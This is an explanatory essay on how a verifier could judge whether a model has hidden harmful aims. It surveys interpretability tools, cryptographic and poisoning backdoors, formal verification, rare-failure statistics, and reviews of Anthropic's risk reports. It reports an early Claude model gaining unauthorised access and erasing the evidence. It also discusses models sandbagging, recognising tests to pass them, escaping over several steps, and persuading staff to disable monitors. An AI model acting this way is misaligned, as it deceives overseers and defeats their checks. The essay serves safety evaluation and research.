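Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders on odd model behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of the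 three tools made the predictions any better than reading the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The English descriptions explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour.

This is evidence against using such tools to explain a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence against using them to find hidden aims. Something in the prompt caused each oddity, whereas a hidden aim would be a concept that comes from the model itself, like the secret word. A tool that is good at noticing what doesn't belong might therefore find a strong, constant aim even if it can't explain a coding mistake. Nobody yet has a confirmed example of a naturally occurring hidden aim on which to test this.

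Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, discovered. Some published model organisms could no longer hold a normal conversation. In one collection of 19, the models that had kept more of their general knowledge were also the ones in which a simple tool revealed the planted behaviour best, with a correlation of 0.76. The tool might therefore work better on a healthy model than these tests suggest. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the altered weights with the original ones,

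W = (1 − q) × W₀ + q × W₁,

where W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the altered one, and q is large enough to keep the planted behaviour but small enough to limit the damage.

Developers have also used the new tools on models with real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The English descriptions indicated that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native speaker, which led Anthropic to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues reply that an AI model could have guessed this cause, and the others in Anthropic's published case studies, from a description of the behaviour alone. A case more relevant to M involves an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which gained access it should not have had and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that the tool described the clean-up as an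 attempt to avoid detection. This supports a suspicion that the actions had already raised, but a verifier of M would want a tool that could raise the suspicion first.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may find more hidden behaviour, but there is a mathematical limit to what any of them can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor. With the right key, the company can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it.

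In one version, the company adds a mechanism that checks whether the smallest digits of an application contain a valid digital signature, and reverses the decision if they do. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find one that triggers the backdoor. This version works with any model, though someone who could read the weights might notice the mechanism.

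Another version stays hidden even from a verifier who has the weights and the training data. It applies to some simple learning methods that begin by choosing numbers at random. The dishonest company instead chooses numbers that look random but contain a pattern only it knows, then follows the normal training procedure. To tell these numbers from random ones, a verifier would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Cryptographers believe no efficient method exists, because it would also solve problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that researchers have long tried and failed to solve efficiently. If they are right, no practical test can distinguish every backdoored model from a clean one.

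The theorem rules out a general guarantee that inspecting any model's weights will expose any backdoor. It doesn't show that real models contain undetectable backdoors. Someone has to plant one deliberately and keep the key. The proof for a verifier with full access covers two simple methods, one of which trains a network with a single hidden layer, and M is far more complicated. If an aim emerged by accident in training, nobody would have used cryptography to hide it.

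*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common kind of attack can't achieve this secrecy. The attacker adds training examples whose labels teach the model to respond to a secret trigger. If the model can learn the rule for the trigger from those examples, a verifier with the same number of examples can learn it too by running the same training. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

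However, the verifier needs labelled examples of the trigger to do this, and Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the random numbers or writes directly to the weights. To prevent the tampering, the verifier could supply the random numbers, or the developer could derive them from a hash of the training data, as in the training checks described earlier. A little extra training by the verifier would not reliably remove backdoors, because the signature-based ones can survive it.

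### Proving something about every input

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification aims to prove a statement about all of them. Consider a tiny network that controls a valve. It receives two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = a − b.

Suppose the valve is safe as long as y stays between −0.75 and 2. There are infinitely many possible readings, but a verifier can work with ranges. Since 2x₁ − x₂ is never more than 2, a is between 0 and 2. By the same reasoning, b is between 0 and 1. Therefore y is always between −1 and 2.

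This proves the upper limit but not the lower one. The calculation allowed a = 0 and b = 1 together, which no single pair of readings produces. The verifier can get a tighter answer by dividing the range of x₁ at 0.5 and 0.75 and repeating the calculation for each part. The lowest possible values of y are then −0.5, −0.75 and −0.5, so the valve is safe for every reading.

With two inputs, three pieces were enough. For a network with billions of weights, the ranges tend to widen at every layer until they are useless, and the number of pieces needed to narrow them can grow beyond what any computer could handle. The valve's safety requirement was also just a pair of numbers, while nobody knows how to write M's requirement, "has no hidden harmful aims", as a formula.

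One response is to derive something simpler from the network and verify that instead. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add. His group's software extracted the network's method and rewrote it as ordinary code, which the group then proved would add any two numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example. Nobody knows whether most of what M does could be rewritten as short code.

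### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader proposal that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, which needs three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states what must or must not happen. A verifier, here meaning a procedure or program, produces a proof or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

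For M, the specification might be that the annual probability of its weights leaving the company is below one in a million. The world model would have to include the cluster, the network, and the staff whom M might persuade to help. The proof would then show that no action by M could raise the probability above that limit. If the world model left out an employee's laptop, M could escape through it even if the proof had no errors.

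Critics think that the world model is the weakest part. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a molecule is harmless to people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but thinks it can't replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who limited themselves to such software would lose out to competitors with more general systems.

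Supporters reply that the world model needn't describe everything. To keep M inside a data centre, it could use pessimistic assumptions about whatever it leaves out, such as counting every outgoing connection as an escape. They also expect AI to make proofs much easier to write. Tegmark wants the law to require quantitative safety limits for the most capable systems, just as it requires drug companies to provide safety figures for a new drug. The reply is convincing for software and some hardware, where engineers decide how the system works. FlashProve's designers, for example, have already proved that their protocol for identifying a model is sound. The reply is much less convincing for biology or human behaviour, and the drug comparison if anything supports the critics, because a drug's safety figures come from trials, not proofs.

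Recent work has focused on learning world models instead of writing them by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve their predictions of the world while building a simplified version that a program can check. It points to methods that measure how much the simplification distorts the original, and to others that guarantee each change to an agent's behaviour is safe under certain conditions. These methods are useful, but the complete system is still a proposal. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that a world model can predict accurately and still lead to unsafe decisions, because mistakes can enter when the agent observes, plans, acts or updates its memory. A verifier would have to check all of these steps.

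### What undecidability rules out

Some people cite Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, to argue that guarantees of AI safety are impossible in principle. Under the theorem, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't.

The reasoning resembles Alan Turing's older proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could tell you whether any given program will ever delete your files. You could take a program that leaves files alone and add an instruction at the end to delete them. The checker's answer about the new program would then tell you whether the original ever stops. Since no method can do that for every program, the perfect checker can't exist.

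This rules out a universal safety checker, but we can still prove that particular programs are safe. For example, we can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will not delete your files, and that the valve network above will not exceed its limits. A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes returning "unknown". A company that ran only the programs its checker approved would reject some safe ones, which may be acceptable for software that guards M's weights.

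Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle when a program has fixed limits on its memory and running time, since a checker could in principle try every case. M has such limits, because its weights are fixed once training ends and it can read only a limited amount of text at once. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and no computer will ever try them all. The result about backdoors is more relevant here than Rice's theorem, because it concerns tests that finish in a reasonable time. Even with M's reply to every possible prompt, someone would still have to decide which replies revealed a harmful aim.

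## Calculating what a clean test record shows

Suppose M passes every test and no inspection of its internals finds anything wrong. How much this should reassure a verifier depends on how many tests there were, how varied they were, and whether a misaligned M would have failed them. The verifier can use statistics to work out much of what the number of tests shows. Whether a misaligned M would have failed is partly a matter of judgement, but the verifier can at least calculate how much the conclusion depends on that judgement.

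### The rule of three

Suppose M reviews 10,000 code changes in a test and never sabotages one. Let p be the chance that it sabotages any given change. If p is the same each time and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record over n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

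Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of an operation with no complications so far.

For M, 10,000 clean runs give an upper limit of 0.03% on the rate of sabotage. If the developer then used M ten million times, that rate would mean about 3,000 acts of sabotage. The true number may well be zero, but the clean record can't rule out 3,000. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the verifier would need three billion clean runs. At a minute each, they would take one machine about 5,700 years, or 10,000 machines about seven months.

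The 95% means that if M's rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. By the rule of three, a model that refuses them all could still have a failure rate of nearly 0.6%. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, argues that such a result is still worth having. It is good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to refuse all 520 requests as one that fails 1% of the time, but a model that fails 0.05% of the time is only about 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails 0.1% of the time.

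### When 10,000 runs are not 10,000 runs

The rule assumes that runs are independent and resemble real use. If a verifier runs 100 prompts 100 times each, it has 10,000 runs but only 100 prompts. M might behave perfectly on all of these and sabotage the work whenever it sees some other kind of prompt. The rule therefore puts the upper limit on the share of prompts that trigger sabotage at 3/100, or 3%, and repeating the same prompts doesn't lower it.

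Running each prompt only once is also a mistake, because a single clean answer can be luck. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs in one set of experiments, even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model's choice of words least random.

Some disasters, such as M escaping, take several steps, and evaluators usually test each step separately from a prepared starting point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a clean record means in these cases depends on how much progress M loses when it fails. Suppose escape takes four steps, and M makes 100 attempts in all, each with a 1% chance of success. If every failure sends M back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of escaping is about one in a million.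 If M keeps its progress, it needs only four successes among the 100 attempts, and the chance is nearly 2%.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts a verifier can allow after seeing ten clean runs at each of four steps, if the verifier wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion is at or below 1%. The limit is 169 attempts if failure erases all progress, but only ten if no progress is lost. M can save files on the company's cluster, so it would probably keep much of its progress.

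Even the lower figure assumes that M never has a better chance of success in use than it had in the test, whatever has happened so far. A shared cause can make this assumption false. Two steps that each work 1% of the time will both work on the first try one time in 10,000 if they succeed for unrelated reasons, but one time in 100 if both work exactly when an administrator has left the firewall off.

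### What aircraft engineers found

Engineers ran into these limits decades ago with software for airliners. Regulators wanted critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software to roughly this standard. Its example has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

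Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. A 1,000-hour test therefore adds very little evidence that the program will run for a million hours, and an observer who is confident that it will must have more or less believed so before the test.

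Some software is very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large failure in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by running many copies for years, so even if M's developer had achieved the same reliability, nobody would know yet.

Safety engineers therefore look for other kinds of evidence. A good record with similar products helps, but less than one might hope. If a method of building software has worked ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should give it an 11 in 12 chance of working next time. Keeping a trusted design simple and changing it only a little at a time also helps. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing a system from the start with few interacting parts, so that engineers can prove things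 about it. M has almost none of these advantages, because it is very complicated and each new model can differ from the last in ways its developer did not plan.

Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, though Littlewood and Strigini think the gain is modest. In practice, regulators often accept good engineering methods in place of a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an avionics standard that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of software development, because the available methods didn't give trustworthy results.

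Another approach is to avoid needing such reliable software. Guidelines for British nuclear plants told engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it had to act, however well its makers had tested it. The plant then needed separate safety mechanisms to be as safe as required. This seems the most useful lesson for M's developer, provided M can't interfere with the other mechanisms.

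Much faster computers now let engineers simulate far more testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this has moved the limits, but point out that the main doubts then shift to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the software that marks the results is correct. Three billion simulated code reviews would be of little use if the grader missed the kind of sabotage that M tended to commit.

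### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A clean record doesn't show how close each prompt came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the near misses to predict how a model will behave when it receives many more prompts than its testers tried.

For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many answers or, with less computation, use the probability the model assigns to each word of a particular harmful answer. They then take the ten highest elicitation probabilities, convert them to a scale on which extreme values tend to fall on a straight line, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

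Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces sabotage one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce sabotage about one time in 60. A verifier who had sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no sabotage.

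Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

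The researchers also tested the method on misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and measured how often each led the model to choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. That was only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it would do with a command line.

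This is probably the best available method for estimating some kinds of rare failure, and an estimate within a factor of ten is often good enough to decide whether to worry. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. That assumption fails if an attacker changes tactics or a developer gives M a new task. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample. They think the line could be extended to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked.

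Claim 4 faces a more basic difficulty. If M behaves well because it recognises a test, then the test prompts and the real ones effectively come from different sources. The probability of sabotage might be practically zero on every test prompt, leaving no near misses from which to forecast sabotage in real use.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how to update a belief when the subject may be behaving differently under test. Suppose a verifier starts with a 10% probability that M has a hidden harmful aim, and that a model without one always passes. If a misaligned model would pass nine times in ten, the probability that M is misaligned after a pass is

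(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 9.1%.

The pass barely changes the estimate. If a misaligned model would pass only one time in ten, the same calculation gives 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. The verifier sees a pass in both cases, and the estimates differ only because the second test is more likely to catch a misaligned model. The table shows the result for other starting beliefs.

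| Probability of misalignment before the test | After a pass, if a misaligned model passes 9 times in 10 | If it passes 5 times in 10 | If it passes 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9.1% |

Aligned models sometimes fail tests too, as when investigators flagged honest models in the sandbagging game. Kaur points out that a test that catches bad models very often is of little use if it also catches good ones very often. Suppose a test fails 90% of misaligned models and 85% of aligned ones. If the probability of misalignment was 10% before the test, a pass lowers it only to about 6.9%. A verifier who is told how often a developer's test catches misaligned models therefore also needs to know how often it fails aligned ones.

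### Repeating the test

Running a weak test many times can make up for its weakness if the results are independent. If a misaligned model has a 90% chance of passing each time, regardless of earlier results, it passes 20 times in a row only about 12% of the time. Twenty passes would lower the verifier's estimate of the probability that the model is misaligned from 10% to about 1.3%.

But whether M recognises a test may depend more on M than on luck. Suppose that eight out of ten misaligned models would recognise every test of this kind and always pass, while the other two would pass each test half the time. A misaligned model picked at random would still pass a single test nine times in ten, so one pass again leaves a 9.1% probability that M is misaligned. After 20 passes, the probability is still about 8.2%, because a model that passes half the time would almost certainly have failed by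 then, but one that recognises every test would not. A thousand more passes would barely lower it.

Kaur makes the more general point that if a model adopts a single policy once it detects a test, all the tests together can reveal only that policy. Adding a different kind of test helps only if a misaligned model that passes the first kind has a fair chance of failing the second.

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently and could outvote a faulty one. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Part of the reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Separate groups' evaluations of M could also fail together, because if M is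 good at detecting tests, it may detect all of theirs, even if the groups have never spoken to one another.

### Measurements and guesses

A verifier can measure some of the numbers in these calculations directly. It can count the runs and the failures, plant known failures to see how many the grader misses, and compare the test prompts with prompts from real use.

Researchers can partly measure how often misaligned models pass a test by running it on models with planted aims. In Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective, the AI auditor missed the objective in at least 85% of attempts, even with its best tools. Running several tests on the same planted models would also show how often the tests miss the same models. But someone still has to judge whether a planted aim resembles one that arose by accident, and that judgment could greatly raise or lower the estimated pass rate.

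The 10% starting probability is almost entirely a judgement. Evidence about earlier models and M's training can inform it, but nobody has a set of models like M in which to count the misaligned ones.

Some people consider such calculations too arbitrary to use. Two verifiers who start from 1% and 50% and apply the same test could end up with 0.1% and 9.1%, or with 0.9% and 47% if the test is weaker. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that some practitioners they respect are "dead set against" putting probabilities on design faults, because they think it wastes effort and tempts people to delude themselves. The risk of self-delusion is real, especially if a developer picks its own numbers after seeing the results.

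Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Someone who says that M is safe enough to use has already judged that the probability of disaster is low. Even the critics, who want better engineering practices instead, need some way to argue that those practices would lead to fewer accidents. If the calculation shows poor grounds for confidence, it is useful to learn that before using the system.

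Avoiding a starting belief is also difficult, because statisticians have several standard ways to represent complete ignorance, and these give different predictions. After 10,000 clean runs, one common choice predicts about 1,000 failures in the next ten million uses and another predicts about 500. Planning around the upper limit from the rule of three would mean preparing for 3,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using a deliberately cautious figure in later decisions can backfire, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

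The objection also applies less to the test than to the final answer. If a misaligned model would pass nine times in ten and an aligned one always would, a pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.9, whether the verifier started at 1% or at 50%. People who disagree completely about M can therefore still agree on how much a pass should change the odds, provided they agree on the two pass rates. The developer and the verifier should write those rates down, with their reasons, before the test begins. If the developer can't give a reason to think that a misaligned M would have failed, the multiplier is close to one, and the verifier's estimate should barely change.

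## Reviewing a developer's whole case that risk is low

No single test settles claim 6, that the catastrophic risk from M is low. Someone has to combine the tests, inspections and calculations into one argument, and this is usually the developer, who knows the most about M but also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. Engineers call the result a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer checks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the evidence is what the developer says it is, which doesn't require repeating every test.

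### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case for M might begin with the claim that using M inside the company for the next six months carries a low risk of catastrophe. The developer divides this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to assess with evidence. One might be that M can't switch off the company's monitoring software unnoticed. The evidence might be that two skilled people spent three weeks trying to do so and failed. The argument is the reason to think this evidence supports the claim, in this case that M is no better at such attacks than those two people.

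The reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the support for the claim. A log of M switching off the monitor would disprove the claim. If the attackers tested software that the company has since replaced, the evidence is out of date. If the company barred the attackers from writing their own programs, the exercise reveals little about M, which writes programs all day, even if it went as the developer reported. A reviewer who checked only that the exercise took place would miss this problem.

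Claims that the developer left out are harder to notice. The case might deal thoroughly with attacks on the monitor but never consider that M could persuade an engineer to turn the monitor off. A reviewer who starts by reading the case will tend to focus on the dangers it covers, so it helps to list the ways M could cause harm before reading it.

The reviewer must also work out which links the conclusion needs. If a claim has two independent supports, one can fail without weakening the claim much. But if the conclusion needs five independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

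METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments in roughly this way since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk. Anthropic published the review alongside the report itself, by Bowman and colleagues, and a second review by members of its own staff. Anthropic also argued that its conclusion would apply to future models within a stated scope, so reviewers can also check whether each new model falls within that scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, first restates Anthropic's case and describes what the company removed from the public version. It then judges separately whether the information is adequate and whether the reasoning is rigorous.

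### A conclusion that was better than its evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 report included a section on the danger that AI might automate research and development (R&D). AI that could do research without people might improve itself faster than anyone could make it safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

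In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing was a problem. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one person's blank answer as a "no".

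METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on full automation. AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it, and that speedup could contribute to the same danger. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have addressed this possibility.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate, and an accurate summary of its review needs both judgements. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of what it had learned since the release of Opus 4.6, including the results of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

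Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one that anticipated the changes. METR recommends that readers use the review of the original. That seems right, because a reader who saw only the corrected report would not learn how careful Anthropic had been before anyone checked its work.

### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic expects to publish a new Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover more than the system cards it issues with each model, which mainly assess what that model can do. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument that risk is low on eight numbered claims, which the table paraphrases.

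| Claim | What Anthropic argues | What could happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A model could do serious damage without anyone noticing |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Faults that Anthropic has already found could be dangerous |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | A model could have a hidden aim that affects nearly everything it does |
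| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | A model could become dangerous in situations that nobody tested |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Safeguards could fail against the problems in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Safeguards could fail against the problem in claim 3 |
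| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Harm could come by a route that the case leaves out |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Somebody could have given a model a harmful aim on purpose |

The risk from each kind of misalignment is roughly the chance that it exists multiplied by the chance that it leads to a catastrophe despite the safeguards. Claims 2, 3, 4 and 8 support a low estimate of the first chance or limit the expected harm directly. Claims 5 and 6 concern the safeguards. Claim 1 lowers the estimated risk from every kind of misalignment, because a model that can't act covertly will have trouble causing a catastrophe even if it is misaligned. If all these products are small, and claim 7 is right that no kind of misalignment has been left out, the total risk is low.

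Claim 5 needs the most detailed support, because different harms call for different safeguards. Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately. A company may be able to undo a bad code change, but it can't recall a copy of the weights that is outside its control. Anthropic also makes a separate claim about diffuse sandbagging, in which a model would underperform slightly across a lot of work, with no single action bad enough to set off an alarm. Anthropic thinks customers' use of the models is less likely to cause harm than its own use.

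Pervasive misalignment is the most worrying part of the case because, if it occurs, the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work. The case therefore depends almost entirely on claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims. It says that its experience with earlier models suggests pervasive misalignment is unlikely, and that its experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour suggests it is somewhat unlikely. It also says that the training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have caused such misalignment, and that their alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

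Four moderately good reasons can add up to a very good one if they are independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer starts with even odds. Each reason for "unlikely" cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were, and each reason for "somewhat unlikely" cuts them to a half. Together the four reduce the odds to

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64,

which is a probability of about 1.5%. If the safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the chance of having a pervasively misaligned model that they can't stop is about 0.6%.

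But the reasons overlap. Developers also judge earlier models partly by alignment assessments, so a hidden aim that such assessments can't detect would weaken both the first and last reasons. If the overlap were so great that only one reason of each strength counted, the odds would be 1/8, a probability of about 11%, and the chance of an unstoppable misaligned model would be about 4.4%. Estimates based on the same four statements can therefore differ by a factor of seven, depending on how far the reviewer thinks the statements share weaknesses.

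Anthropic lists some of the defeaters itself. It acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which would undermine claim 1, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, which would weaken the alignment assessment behind claim 3. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Capabilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as models get larger, so experience with earlier models may be a poor guide. Anthropic deserves credit for including these defeaters, and they are a good place for a reviewer to start, but the list is limited to those the company was able to think of.

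Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. In 186 pages, Claude may well catch inconsistencies that a tired person would miss. But its approval is weak evidence for claim 3, because a Claude with a hidden aim would have reason to approve the assessment.

Claim 7 is the hardest to review from the document alone. The report's core threat models leave out cyberattacks, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This omission means that "low" is not Anthropic's estimate of the total risk from its models, though it doesn't make the rating for misalignment wrong.

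### A light review in October

METR published its response on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report because they started before the company gave METR wider access. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

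Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its claims support one another and whether it leaves out an obvious danger. They can't tell whether a monitor performs as well as reported, or whether the sample of transcripts behind a statistic is representative. METR's agreement is therefore useful evidence about Anthropic's reasoning, but adds little evidence about the facts Anthropic supplied. For the same reason, a fault in the methodology is more troubling here than in May, when METR could fill the gap with its own results.

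Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions before publication. This is reassuring about this review, but a general right of veto still makes a set of published reviews less informative, because readers can't tell how many reviews a company blocked.

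The report stopped at 15 July, so the case that METR reviewed did not cover two models that Anthropic finished training later. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Readers who saw "METR affirms risk is low" on 20 October might have mistaken it for a statement about the models Anthropic was then using.

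### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

The dispute about research automation concerns an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy, a level of progress meant to be reached before the danger arrives. The main question became whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

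Anthropic was less certain in its private report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it left readers more certain than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

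METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. METR's agreement that the risk was low therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed.

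This time METR had much more information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, is based on an 11-week investigation. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists what METR could examine, including scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 key staff. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews.

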